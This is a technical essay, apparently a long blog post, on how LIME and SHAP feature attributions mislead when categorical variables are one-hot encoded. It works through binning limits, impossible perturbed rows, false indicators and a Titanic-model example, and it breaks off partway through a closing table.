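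The attributions also become slopes per standard deviation, as Patel points out, instead of differences between two averages. In model A, the attribution for Farming would be −0.11 × 0.4 = −0.044, while default binning gives +0.11. The negative number describes the effect of increasing the Farming column, and it would be the same for a worker in Farming. The label contains only the column's name, so it doesn't show this change.

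With binning off, the explained instance's value does affect which columns LIME lists. When a user asks for more than six features, LIME multiplies each column's coefficient by the instance's standardised value and selects the columns with the largest products, ignoring sign. For the Farming column, the standardised value is −0.5 for a worker outside Farming and +2 for a worker in Farming. Columns for rare values that the person doesn't have are therefore likely to drop out of the list, which hides some of the clutter but doesn't make the remaining numbers more reliable.

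Users can also switch binning off by accident, because many one-hot encoders return a sparse matrix, a format that stores only the nonzero entries. A copy of LIME's table code on Hugging Face skips binning for sparse data and alters only the columns that are nonzero in the explained instance. For the Sales worker, occupation_Sales varies from row to row, while occupation_Clerical and occupation_Farming stay at 0. No row can then have two occupations, but LIME also never tests the model on a Clerical or Farming worker.

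Some users list every one-hot column in `categorical_features`, which seems reasonable because the columns come from a categorical variable. LIME then samples exact zeros and ones at the training frequencies. In a notebook, the table beside the chart shows "occupation_Farming=0" with the value "True". A hurried reader could take this to mean that the person works in Farming, but "True" means that the column equals 0, so the person does not.

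This setting removes the fractional values, but LIME still produces impossible rows because it draws each column independently. Apart from the labels, the result is the same as with default binning if no column is 1 in more than 75 percent of the rows.

### How a common value disappears

The 75 percent limit comes from the way LIME bins columns. LIME's `discretize` module calculates the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a column, removes duplicates, and uses the remaining values as boundaries between bins. A value equal to a boundary falls into the bin below it. In a column of zeros and ones, the bins therefore depend on how common the ones are.

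| Share of rows with 1 | Percentiles | Boundaries | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | x <= 0.00 | x > 0.00 |
| 25% to 75% | 0, 0 or 1, 1 | 0 and 1 | x <= 0.00 | 0.00 < x <= 1.00 |
| Above 75% | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | x <= 1.00 | x <= 1.00 |

(If the share is exactly 25, 50 or 75 percent, a boundary can fall between 0 and 1, but zeros and ones still end up in different bins.)

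In the first two cases, LIME puts zeros and ones in different bins. In the last, both fall into the same bin, labeled "x <= 1.00", which includes every row in the table. Every perturbed row then matches the explained instance in that column, so the column's indicator is always 1. The surrogate can't estimate an effect from a constant indicator, so the attribution is zero regardless of how strongly the column affects the black box.

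If 80 percent of the workers were in Sales, a Sales worker's explanation would give occupation_Sales an attribution of zero, and the only occupations with nonzero attributions would be ones the worker doesn't have. This would not happen if LIME received occupation as a single column. The rule can also affect variables with two values. More than three quarters of the people aboard the Titanic were male, so gender can get an attribution of zero in an explanation of a survival model.

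LIME still passes values for this column to the black box, and they are wrong too. The single bin covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so LIME draws fractions from it. When 80 percent of the column's original values are ones, the drawn values average about 0.62. About 30 percent of them are below 0.5, so a tree that splits at 0.5 treats the column as off in that share of the perturbed rows instead of 20 percent. If the column interacts with others in the model, this changes their attributions as well.

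Other settings raise or avoid the limit. Declaring the column categorical bypasses the bins, so zeros and ones stay separate. With `discretizer='decile'`, LIME cuts the column at its nine deciles, which raises the limit to 90 percent. With `discretizer='entropy'`, it fits a small decision tree to the training labels, which normally cuts the column at 0.5, separating zeros from ones however common they are. LIME can still generate impossible rows under any of these settings.

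The R version of LIME doesn't have this fault. According to its source file *R/a_dataframe.R*, when a column has too few distinct quantiles, it warns the user and switches to four bins of equal width, which puts 0 in the first bin and 1 in the last. It also recognises R's type for categorical variables and automatically creates one same-value indicator. But if the user has already split the variable into one-hot columns, the R version too treats them as separate features.

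### Why the explanation becomes less local

LIME's default kernel width grows with the square root of the number of columns. Each mismatched column therefore reduces a row's weight by less when the table has more columns. With the default width, a row keeps the fraction

exp(−1 / (1.125 × number of columns))

of its weight for every mismatch. Patel's census data has 12 columns before one-hot encoding and 106 after it. A row would keep 93 percent of its weight per mismatch in the first form and 99 percent in the second.

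One-hot encoding also makes each change of category count as two mismatches. If a worker moves from Sales to Farming, one column turns off and another turns on. The extra mismatch makes up for only a small part of the loss. In the census data, eight of the 12 columns are categorical and four are numerical. A person who differs from the explained instance in all 12 columns has a weight of 0.41 in the original table. After one-hot encoding, the same person has 2 × 8 + 4 = 20 mismatches out of 106 and a weight of 0.85, so LIME would treat them almost like a close neighbour.

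The practical effect can be small because the default kernel isn't very local to begin with. In the earlier example of a tree that returns a high value only for Sales workers with long hours, LIME gave a worker with shorter hours a false attribution of 0.14, and it would have been 0.15 with no distance weighting. The effect matters more when a prediction depends on several other columns at once.

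The double counting also makes a difference in occupation count twice as much as a difference in age bin, only because of the encoding. If the user drops one occupation's column as the reference category, the distances between occupations also become uneven. With Clerical as the reference, switching from Sales to Clerical changes one column, while switching from Sales to Farming changes two. LIME therefore treats Clerical workers as more similar to the Sales worker than Farming workers are, even though the user may have dropped the Clerical column only because it comes first alphabetically.

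With a full set of one-hot columns, narrowing the kernel to restore locality gives impossible rows even more influence. As the table of eight combinations shows, a valid change of occupation always produces two mismatches. LIME treats rows with only one mismatch in the occupation columns as more similar, but all of these rows have either no occupation or two. Among the rows that differ from the Sales worker in at least one occupation column, real Clerical and Farming workers carry 26 percent of the weight at the default width. At a width of 0.5 they carry only 6 percent, and LIME bases its occupation attributions almost entirely on comparisons with people who have two occupations or none.

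## What does an indicator set to false say, and when does it mislead?

With one-hot columns, many lines of a LIME explanation concern categories that the person does not belong to. The Sales worker's explanation includes the line "occupation_Farming <= 0.00". Its attribution is the black box's average output with the Farming column off minus its average output with the column on. This is not the difference between the Sales worker and a Farming worker, because LIME can turn the Farming column on while the Sales column stays on. Two models with identical outputs for every real person can give the line opposite signs. The line is easiest to interpret when the analyst has dropped a reference category.

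A false indicator is a one-hot column that is 0 for the explained instance but still gets an attribution. False indicators usually far outnumber the columns set to 1. In Patel's census data, 8 of the 102 one-hot columns are 1 for any one person and 94 are 0. Patel did not give LIME the encoded columns, partly because occupation alone would have received 15 attributions, 14 of them for occupations the person doesn't have.

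### What LIME compares

Because LIME's indicators record matches and the Sales worker has a 0 in the Farming column, the surrogate's indicator is 1 in perturbed rows where that column is off and 0 in rows where it is on. This reversal gives

attribution of a false indicator = average output with the column off − average output with the column on.

A positive attribution to "Farming <= 0.00" means that turning the Farming column on lowers the output. A reader who notices the long positive bar and the word "Farming" but overlooks "<= 0.00" will conclude the opposite.

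LIME draws the columns independently, so the other two occupation columns take the same mix of values whether Farming is off or on. The table shows what LIME compares in each case, with shares calculated before LIME applies the distance weights.

| Other columns that are on | Share of rows | Farming off | Farming on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 29% | Sales worker | Farming and Sales |
| Clerical | 19% | Clerical worker | Clerical and Farming |
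| neither | 36% | no occupation | Farming worker |
| both | 16% | Clerical and Sales | all three |

In each of the four lines, at least one side of the comparison is an impossible row, because turning a single column on or off always changes the number of occupations. The third line includes real Farming workers, but LIME compares them with people who have no occupation.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes the same problem for SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. The paper warns that changing one-hot columns independently can produce combinations that are "not meaningful in the original feature space".

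The Farming line had a weight of +0.11 for the earlier model A and −0.15 for model B, although both models predict 0.19 less for a real Farming worker than for a Sales worker. In model A, turning Sales off lowers the output by 0.08 and turning Farming on lowers it by another 0.11. In model B, turning Sales off lowers the output by 0.34 and turning Farming on raises it by 0.15. The weight on the false Farming indicator reflects only the effect of turning Farming on and leaves out the effect of turning Sales off.

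### Two columns for one fact

The problem is easiest to see for a variable with two values. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and has two columns for smoking. For a non-smoker, smoker=yes is 0 and smoker=no is 1. An explanation might give both columns high importance, which is redundant, or give high importance to smoker=yes being 0 and low importance to smoker=no being 1, which is counter-intuitive. The paper is about SHAP, but the same thing happens in LIME.

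Suppose a linear model predicts a cancer probability of 0.20 for smokers and 0.05 for non-smokers. The model can produce this 0.15 difference in several ways, and LIME's explanation for a non-smoker depends on which one the model uses.

| How the model produces the difference | smoker=yes is 0 | smoker=no is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| adds 0.15 for smoker=yes | −0.15 | 0 |
| subtracts 0.15 for smoker=no | 0 | −0.15 |
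| does half of each | −0.075 | −0.075 |

All three models make the same prediction for every real person. A decision tree could likewise split on either column, because both splits separate the same people. The order of the columns or a random tie-break may determine which one it uses. If LIME received smoking as a single categorical column, it would report −0.15 for all three models.

Hwang and colleagues also consider a racially biased lending model. Its explanation for a White applicant may give high positive weights to both race=White being 1 and race=Black being 0. The second weight, which is on an indicator set to false, appears to be direct evidence of discrimination. It can be, but the absence of such a weight does little to show that a model is unbiased.

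Suppose two lending models give White and Asian applicants an approval probability of 0.7 and otherwise identical Black applicants 0.5. The first starts at 0.7 and subtracts 0.2 for race=Black. The second starts at 0.5 and adds 0.2 for race=White or race=Asian.

| Applicant | Indicator | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | race=White is 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| White | race=Black is 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
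| White | race=Asian is 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Black | race=Black is 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Black | race=White is 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Black | race=Asian is 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

An auditor who looks only at the race=Black column would find the bias in the first model and miss it in the second. Deleting all indicators set to false from the explanation wouldn't solve the problem either, because a Black applicant's explanation for the second model would then contain only one line about race, with an attribution of zero. Hwang and colleagues add up the weights of all the race columns to estimate the total effect of race.

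### Equivalent linear models

With three or more categories, a linear model can also produce the same outputs from different intercepts and weights. Suppose a variable has the values A, B and C, and a model has an intercept of 0.4 and weights of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. It returns 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C. A second model with an intercept of 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.0 returns the same three values. Every real row has exactly one column on, so lowering the intercept by 0.2 and raising all three weights by 0.2 leaves the output unchanged.

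In a linear model, a column's attribution equals its weight when the column is on and the negative of its weight when the column is off. The table gives LIME's attributions for an instance of A. It includes two more models that make the same predictions. The usual penalties on large weights would select these two models if the penalty were very small and did not apply to the intercept.

| Model | Intercept | Weights for A, B, C | A is 1 | B is 0 | C is 0 |
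|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.30, 0.10, −0.20 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.00 | +0.50 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.47 | 0.23, 0.03, −0.27 | +0.23 | −0.03 | +0.27 |
| Lasso penalty | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.00, −0.30 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.30 |

In the first explanation, not being C raises the output by 0.20, while in the second it has no effect. Both numbers describe their models correctly, but the difference between them doesn't change the prediction for any real person. We could add any other constant to the three weights and subtract it from the intercept without changing those predictions, so a false indicator can have any attribution.

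If LIME receives the variable as a single categorical column, this freedom disappears. With training frequencies of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, the average output for B and C is (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.38. The same-value indicator therefore gets 0.70 − 0.38 = 0.32 for all four models.

A reader can still compare categories by combining attributions from the separate columns, at least in a linear model. In each row of the table, the attribution for "C is 0" is 0.30 higher than the one for "B is 0", which is the real difference between B and C. The attributions for "A is 1" and "C is 0" always add up to 0.50, the real difference between A and C. But a reader can't interpret a single attribution without knowing how the model divides the effect among the columns.

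Garreau and von Luxburg consider it desirable that LIME explains an additive model column by column, and I agree for columns such as age and hours. This has a drawback for one-hot columns, because each column's contribution to the model is partly arbitrary and LIME reproduces it.

### Equivalent trees

The order of splits in a decision tree has an effect similar to shifting the intercept and weights in a linear model. Suppose two trees predict a passenger's chance of surviving a shipwreck from three one-hot columns for first, second and third class.

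- Tree 1 first asks whether the passenger is in third class. If so, it returns 0.1. If not, it asks about first class and returns 0.8 for yes and 0.4 for no.
- Tree 2 first asks whether the passenger is in first class. If so, it returns 0.8. If not, it asks about third class and returns 0.1 for yes and 0.4 for no.

Both trees give 0.8 for first class, 0.4 for second and 0.1 for third. Neither uses the second-class column, so the four combinations of the other two columns cover every case.

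| First class | Third class | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The trees differ only in the last row, for a passenger who is in first and third class at once. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose LIME turns each column on in half of the perturbed rows and gives them all the same weight. The explained instance is a third-class passenger.

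In tree 1, the average output is 0.1 with the third-class column on and (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6 with it off, so "is third class" gets −0.50. The average output is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25 with the first-class column off and (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45 with it on, so "is not first class" gets −0.20. The same calculation for tree 2 gives very different numbers.

| Indicator | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|
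| is third class | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| is not first class | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| is not second class | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The passenger's low chance of survival seems to result mainly from being in third class under tree 1, and mainly from not being in first class under tree 2. If x is a tree's output for the impossible passenger, the two attributions are −0.55 + x/2 and −0.15 − x/2. No training row contains such a passenger, so the data do not determine x, which depends on which indicator the tree tests first.

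The zero weight for second class is also misleading. Moving the passenger to second class would raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.4, but the second-class column has no effect because the trees identify that class by ruling out the other two. LIME is correct to give zero weight to a column the model doesn't use, but the model's predictions may still differ for that category. With a single same-value indicator, and first and second class equally common, the indicator's weight would be 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.50 for both trees.

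A random forest can contain both kinds of tree, because it trains each tree on a different random sample and the sample can affect which question comes first. If half the trees were like tree 1 and half like tree 2, "is third class" would get −0.325 and "is not first class" would get −0.375. Retraining the forest with a different random seed could change the proportions and reverse the order of these two lines, without changing any real prediction.

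Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME gives similar attributions to two black boxes with similar outputs, but the bound depends on the largest difference between the outputs anywhere in the region LIME samples from. With one-hot columns, that region includes impossible rows. The two trees give the same output for every real passenger but differ by 0.7 on the impossible one, so the result doesn't guarantee similar explanations.

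If the trees also agreed on impossible rows, LIME would treat them alike, because it uses only their outputs. But TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the internal structure of the trees, can give different attributions to trees that compute the same function. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows this with two trees that begin with different splits.

Accurate models often produce different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the attributions of two tree-based models, and of 0.42 between those of a tree-based model and a linear one. Such models usually also differ in some of their predictions on real data, so one-hot columns need not be the cause of the different attributions.

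### A false indicator in a published explanation

Labels can make false indicators even harder to read. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) used LIME to explain a flood-insurance model's prediction of one policyholder's loss ratio, which measures how large a claim is likely to be. Five of the ten features in their table are one-hot columns for two variables.

| Feature | Weight |
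|---|---|
| basement 3 | +0.1935 |
| basement 1 | +0.0054 |
| basement 2 | +0.0048 |
| flood zone: V zone | −0.0078 |
| flood zone: other A zone | −0.0069 |

A building has one basement type and belongs to one flood zone, so at least three of these five columns are 0 for the policyholder. The table gives the columns' names but not their values.

LIME's indicators usually record matches with the policyholder's own values. If they do here, the largest weight has two possible meanings. If the policyholder has basement type 3, having it raises the predicted loss ratio by 0.19. If not, the *absence* of basement type 3 raises it by 0.19. Someone thinking about altering a building would draw opposite conclusions from these two readings, and the table alone does not show which is correct.

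Fernandes Machado and Huang note that one-hot columns can make explanations "difficult to interpret for non-technical users" and that attributions do not translate into recommended changes. They prefer counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the input that would bring the prediction into a desired range. For this policyholder, they found four sets of changes that would lower the predicted loss ratio from 0.40 to between 0.17 and 0.34, three of which involve a different basement type.

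*Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2021) handles columns that are 0 differently, by examining the paths that lead to a forest's prediction. If a person's height is "short" and the column for "tall" appears in those paths, the method lists "tall" as an alternative value that may change the prediction. Readers of a false indicator are likely to wonder whether belonging to the other category would matter, and the list answers that question. However, the method requires access to the trees, which LIME is designed to work without.

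### When a false indicator does carry information

An indicator set to false is more useful when the analyst has dropped the column for a reference category. A row of zeros then validly represents that category, so LIME can compare two possible people by turning on a single column, which it can't do with a full set of one-hot columns.

Seldon's *Handling categorical variables with KernelSHAP*, a notebook that explains an income model, drops the first value of each categorical variable. The stated reason is that a full set of columns would make the model's coefficients hard to interpret. With a full set, changes to the weights can offset a change to the intercept, which is why the four models for A, B and C were equivalent. With one column dropped, changing the intercept would change the predictions for the reference category, which has no weight of its own to offset it, so only one set of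 weights fits.

The notebook has eight categorical variables and 45 one-hot columns. In the first training row, seven columns are 1, one for each variable except sex. The only column for sex is "Sex_1.0", which is 1 for men and 0 for women, and this person is a woman. If LIME explained a prediction for her, "Sex_1.0 <= 0.00" would mean "female". Its attribution would be the average output for women minus the average output for men, with no impossible values of sex in either group.

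With more than two categories, the meaning depends on whether the person belongs to the reference category. In a linear model,

attribution of a false indicator = output for the reference category − output for the category named in the column.

For a person in the reference category, the attribution of an indicator set to false compares their own category directly with the named one. For anyone else, it compares two categories they don't belong to. The table shows LIME's attributions for an instance of A when the outputs are again 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C.

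| Dropped column | A is 1 | B is 0 | C is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (no column) | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| B | +0.20 | (no column) | +0.30 |
| C | +0.50 | −0.30 | (no column) |

If the analyst drops A, both false indicators give correct comparisons. The output for A is 0.20 higher than for B and 0.50 higher than for C. If the analyst drops C, "B is 0" gets −0.30, even though A has a higher output than B. The number is negative because C has a lower output than B, but that comparison is irrelevant to this person, who is in A.

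When an analyst drops one category as the reference, LIME doesn't print its name, so the reader has to know which one it was. For a person in that category, the explanation lists only categories the person doesn't belong to. In pbiecek and hbaniecki's Titanic notebook, a first-class passenger could get six lines about class, none of which mentions first class.

A row of zeros looks the same whether it stands for the reference category or for no occupation. A reader can tell which by checking the encoding step, or by seeing whether a variable with n values has n columns or n − 1.

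Dropping a column works less well for models that are not additive, because LIME can still set two of the remaining columns to true at once. The two trees use only the columns for first and third class, so dropping the second-class column leaves the trees unchanged and makes second class the reference category. The attributions for a second-class passenger are as follows.

| Indicator | Real difference | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
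|---|---|---|---|
| is not first class | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| is not third class | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.15 |

The signs are now correct for both trees, but the sizes still depend on what each tree returns for a passenger in first and third class at once.

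## How different do the two explanations look for one real prediction?

The Titanic notebook from the University of Warsaw explains one passenger's prediction with both one-hot and categorical encodings. With one-hot columns, the largest attribution is for a crew group he was not in, and third class, where he travelled, has the third largest. With class declared categorical, "class=3rd" has by far the largest attribution. Neither explanation gives any weight to gender, although similar models trained on the same data rely on it more than on any other variable.

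The passenger is the first of 2,207 people in the table. According to *Datasets and models*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's book *Explanatory Model Analysis*, he was a 42-year-old man who boarded at Southampton, travelled third class without family and paid about 7 pounds. He did not survive. pbiecek and hbaniecki trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. It gave him a 1 percent chance of survival, compared with an average of 32 percent for everyone aboard.

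The notebook prints the attributions from two runs with one-hot columns and shows several other runs only as charts. Of the two printed runs, the table below uses the one that calls the LIME library directly, as the categorical run does. The column sibsp counts siblings and spouses aboard, and parch counts parents and children.

| Rank | One-hot columns | Attribution | Class and harbour declared categorical | Attribution |
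|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | class_deck crew <= 0.00 | −0.239 | class=3rd | −0.258 |
| 2 | class_restaurant staff <= 0.00 | +0.163 | sibsp <= 0.00 | +0.043 |
| 3 | 0.00 < class_3rd <= 1.00 | −0.144 | age > 38.00 | −0.036 |
| 4 | age > 38.00 | −0.078 | 0.00 < fare <= 7.15 | +0.023 |
| 5 | class_2nd <= 0.00 | +0.075 | parch <= 0.00 | +0.015 |
| 6 | embarked_Cherbourg <= 0.00 | −0.060 | embarked=Southampton | −0.010 |
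| 7 | 0.00 < fare <= 7.15 | −0.037 | gender_male <= 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 8 | embarked_Queenstown <= 0.00 | +0.029 | | |
| 9 | sibsp <= 0.00 | +0.026 | | |
| 10 | 0.00 < embarked_Southampton <= 1.00 | +0.021 | | |

### The class lines in words

Each line about class compares the model's average output with one column off and with the same column on.

| Line | Meaning | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
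| class_deck crew <= 0.00: −0.239 | The average survival chance is 24 points lower with the deck crew column off. | He was in the deck crew, and this lowered his chances. |
| class_restaurant staff <= 0.00: +0.163 | The average is 16 points higher with the restaurant staff column off. | He worked in the restaurant, and this helped him. |
| 0.00 < class_3rd <= 1.00: −0.144 | The average is 14 points lower with the third-class column on. | Third class mattered less than the deck crew did. |
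| class_2nd <= 0.00: +0.075 | The average is 7 points higher with the second-class column off. | He would have been worse off in second class. |

The first misreading gets the direction wrong. According to *Datasets and models*, the deck crew survived about as often as first-class passengers, and the negative number means the model raises the estimate for them.

A reader who notices the "<= 0.00" may still wrongly conclude that the model gave this man a low chance of survival mainly because he was not in the deck crew. Only 3 percent of the people aboard, about 66, were in the deck crew. This "reason" also applies to the other 97 percent, including most of those who survived.

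The number also rests on an odd comparison. About 150 of LIME's 5,000 perturbed rows have the deck crew column on. The group sizes in *Datasets and models* imply that only 39 percent of these describe someone who is in the deck crew and nothing else. The rest describe someone who is also in another group, such as third class or the engineers. Because the notebook dropped the column for first class, switching off the deck crew column in a valid row produces a first-class passenger. No row provides the comparison a reader would expect, between a sailor and an ordinary third-class passenger.

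Across the whole sample, about 30 percent of the perturbed rows have two classes or two harbours. First class appears in 38 percent of the perturbed rows but only 15 percent of the rows in the real table.

The model gives this passenger a 1 percent chance, so no change to him can lower that chance by more than one point. Five of the ten one-hot lines have positive attributions larger than 0.01, so none of those five can be literally true of him. For example, making him a restaurant worker cannot lower his chance by 16 points, and moving him to second class cannot lower it by 7. The attributions describe averages over perturbed rows, many of which have a much higher predicted chance than he does.

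Three of the categorical explanation's seven lines have the same fault. For example, having no siblings or spouse aboard cannot have added 4 points to a total of 1.

Its main line is much easier to read. "class=3rd: −0.258" means that the average survival chance is 26 points lower for third class than for the other groups together, and a layperson will at least get the direction right. Those other groups are 59 percent crew, 22 percent first class and 19 percent second class, but many readers would assume they are only first and second class. The largest single group is the victualling crew, who fed and served the passengers.

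Southampton also gets a different weight in each explanation, +0.021 as a one-hot column and −0.010 as a categorical value. The notebook dropped the column for Belfast, so the one-hot run compares Southampton with Belfast whenever the other two harbour columns are 0, which happens in 83 percent of the comparisons. In the categorical run, the comparison group is 46 percent Cherbourg and only 33 percent Belfast. Both weights are small enough to be noise, but Southampton could well be better than one mixture of harbours and worse than another.

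### Why gender gets zero

The last line of the categorical explanation is "gender_male <= 1.00: 0.0". A layperson would conclude that the model ignores gender, which would be surprising because women and children had priority in the ship's lifeboats.

The zero comes from how LIME bins gender. pbiecek and hbaniecki kept gender as a 0/1 column because, according to a comment in their code, an XGBoost setting for categorical variables did not work properly yet. They listed class and harbour as categorical for LIME but not gender, so LIME cut gender at its quartiles. *Datasets and models* gives the share of men as 78 percent. Because this is above the 75 percent limit, men and women fall into the same bin and the indicator is always 1.

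Southampton accounts for 73.2 percent of the rows. If about 40 more people had boarded there, its attribution in the one-hot runs would have dropped to zero too.

The one-hot explanation also gives gender a weight of zero, but the reader doesn't see it because LIME lists at most ten features and this table has 14 columns.

Other notebooks from the course show how much gender affects the predictions, though they use a smaller XGBoost model, with 50 trees instead of 200, trained on two thirds of the same data. In *Materials towards Homework 4*, Biecek and Baniecki (2022) set everyone's gender to the same value and left the other columns unchanged. The average predicted chance of survival was 77 percent when everyone was a woman and 23 percent when everyone was a man.

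In *Materials towards Homework 5* (2022), Biecek and Baniecki shuffled one column at a time and measured how much worse the model became at ranking survivors above victims. Shuffling gender doubled the error from 0.19 to 0.38, while shuffling class raised it only to 0.29. Their *Materials towards Homework 6* (2022) reports that the model predicts survival 11.6 times as often for women as for men.

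These figures are averages for a smaller model, and the LIME notebook has no test that switches this man's gender. Still, a larger model trained on the same table is unlikely to ignore gender.

LIME can report the effect of gender when it receives the variable as categorical. R4DS's *Code Examples in R*, a reading group's notes on the LIME chapter of *Explanatory Model Analysis*, explains a random forest's prediction for Johnny D, an invented eight-year-old boy in first class. The R version of LIME gives these attributions:

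- gender = male: −0.395
- age <= 22: +0.173
- class = 1st: +0.146

The notes repeat the explanation with two other R packages, and gender again has the largest coefficient. One of them, localModel, gives −0.402 for being male and +0.156 for "class = 1st, 2nd, deck crew". Biecek and Staniak explain in *LIME-Based Explanations with Interpretable Inputs Based on Ceteris Paribus Profiles* that localModel builds its indicators from the model's local behaviour, so it can group several values of a variable. The grouping suggests that the forest treats the deck crew much like first class for this boy. The other package, iml, gives −1.601 for gender and +0.199 for class. A probability cannot change by 1.6, so these coefficients must be on another scale.

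### A man explained with women

The single bin for gender also affects the other attributions. LIME fills the gender column with fractions between 0 and 1, which average about 0.61, and the model has to treat each fraction as either male or female.

In *Materials towards Homework 4*, the smaller model's average prediction is 0.771 when gender_male is 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. It drops to 0.227 at exactly 1.00, so the model treats anyone with a value below 1 as a woman.

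The model in the categorical LIME run builds trees with the same method (`tree_method="hist"`), so its threshold should be in the same place. If it is, the model treats almost all of the 4,999 altered passengers as women, because LIME's fractions are practically never exactly 1. The unaltered passenger is then almost the only man in the sample, and the −0.258 for third class describes how much third class lowers a woman's predicted chance. The comparison group includes female engine-room crew, though the model can have been trained on few or no such women.

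LIME's sampling makes this worse because it draws values within a bin from a truncated bell curve, which an earlier update introduced, according to the library's *Releases* page on GitHub. If the curve continued beyond 1, about 30 percent of the draws would be above 1 and count as men. If pbiecek and hbaniecki had listed gender as categorical, LIME would have drawn exact zeros and ones, and 78 percent of the perturbed passengers would have been men.

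The one-hot model probably puts the threshold halfway instead, at 0.5, because the notebook does not choose a tree-building method for it and that version of XGBoost defaults to one that does this for a table this small. About a third of the perturbed passengers would then count as women. The two explanations therefore seem to describe quite different mixes of men and women, which could account for much of the gap between −0.144 and −0.258 for third class.

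### How much of the difference is chance?

The two one-hot runs with printed attributions explain the same passenger with the same model and table. The first run uses dalex, a package that calls LIME and sets some of its options automatically. The remaining differences between the runs come from LIME's random sampling.

| Line | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| class_deck crew <= 0.00 | −0.235 | −0.239 | 0.004 |
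| class_restaurant staff <= 0.00 | +0.144 | +0.163 | 0.018 |
| 0.00 < class_3rd <= 1.00 | −0.132 | −0.144 | 0.011 |
| class_2nd <= 0.00 | +0.034 | +0.075 | 0.041 |
| embarked_Cherbourg <= 0.00 | −0.095 | −0.060 | 0.034 |
| embarked_Queenstown <= 0.00 | +0.053 | +0.029 | 0.023 |
| age > 38.00 | −0.084 | −0.078 | 0.006 |
| sibsp <= 0.00 | +0.075 | +0.026 | 0.049 |

The top three attributions keep their order and nearly their size across the two runs, so chance does not explain why two crew groups outrank or rival third class. The lower ones are much less stable. The attribution for second class more than doubles in the second run, moving it from ninth place to fifth. The victualling crew (+0.039) and the engineering crew (−0.012) appear only in the first run, and fare and Southampton take their places in the second.

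Differences of this size are to be expected. The standard error of an attribution is roughly

s / √(N × p × (1 − p)),

where s is the standard deviation of the black box's outputs, N is the number of perturbed rows and p is the share of rows with the column on. If s is about 0.4, the standard error for second class is 0.017, and two runs will typically differ by about 0.024. The observed 0.041 is on the high side but not remarkable.

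For the deck crew, the same formula gives a typical difference of 0.047, because so few rows have that column on. The agreement to within 0.004 is therefore partly luck. With one-hot columns, the attributions for small groups are the noisiest, and here two small groups are at the top of the list.

### Two models and one passenger

Another weakness of the comparison is that the explanations come from two different models. pbiecek and hbaniecki trained one on one-hot columns and the other on the original categories. Both have 200 trees with at most four levels of splits, but the second can separate several classes from the others in a single split, and it uses the different tree-building method described above. The notebook also does not print the second model's prediction for this passenger, so the two explanations may be for different predicted values.

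Fare gives a rough idea of how much this matters. LIME binned it the same way in both runs, yet its attribution changed from −0.037 to +0.023, a difference of 0.06. The attribution for third class changed by 0.11. Encoding may well be part of the reason, but the notebook's comparison can't separate its effect from those of the change of model, the treatment of gender and chance. A clean test would run LIME on the one-hot model twice, once with the one-hot table and once with the original columns and a function that encodes them.

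The notebook is also a fairly mild case of one-hot encoding because it drops one column per variable. About 70 percent of its perturbed rows have a possible combination of class and harbour. Keeping the columns for first class and Belfast would have reduced that share to about 25 percent.

The passenger is also unusual because his prediction is only 1 percent, which makes the mistake visible. If his prediction were near the middle of the range, such as 50 percent, a positive attribution of 0.16 could be true, and a reader would have no such warning.

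## Can the separate attributions be added up, and does SHAP avoid the problem?

A reader may want to add up the separate attributions for one variable. With SHAP, the sum is correct if the model is additive, but with LIME, a simple sum can mislead even for a linear model, unless the variable has only two values. Weighting the attributions by category frequency corrects the LIME sum for linear models, but not for trees. SHAP's individual attributions are as arbitrary as LIME's, but some SHAP packages can treat all of a variable's columns as one feature, which removes the impossible rows.

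SHAP's attributions always add up to the model's prediction for one row minus its average prediction, whereas LIME's have no fixed total. SHAP reveals the row's values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the average output. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. KernelSHAP, the version for black boxes, fills in the unrevealed features with values from a sample of real rows, called the background data.

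### Plain totals for a linear model

To estimate the total effect of race, Hwang and colleagues add up the SHAP values of its one-hot columns. For a linear model, it is easy to check whether such a total is correct. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, the SHAP value of a column in such a model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The average of a one-hot column is the category's frequency, so

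SHAP total = weight of own category − frequency-weighted average of all the weights.

The table shows the result for an instance of A in each of the four equivalent models, where A, B and C have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last column gives the sum of LIME's attributions for each model.

| Model | SHAP: A is 1 | SHAP: B is 0 | SHAP: C is 0 | SHAP total | LIME total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
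| First | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.04 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
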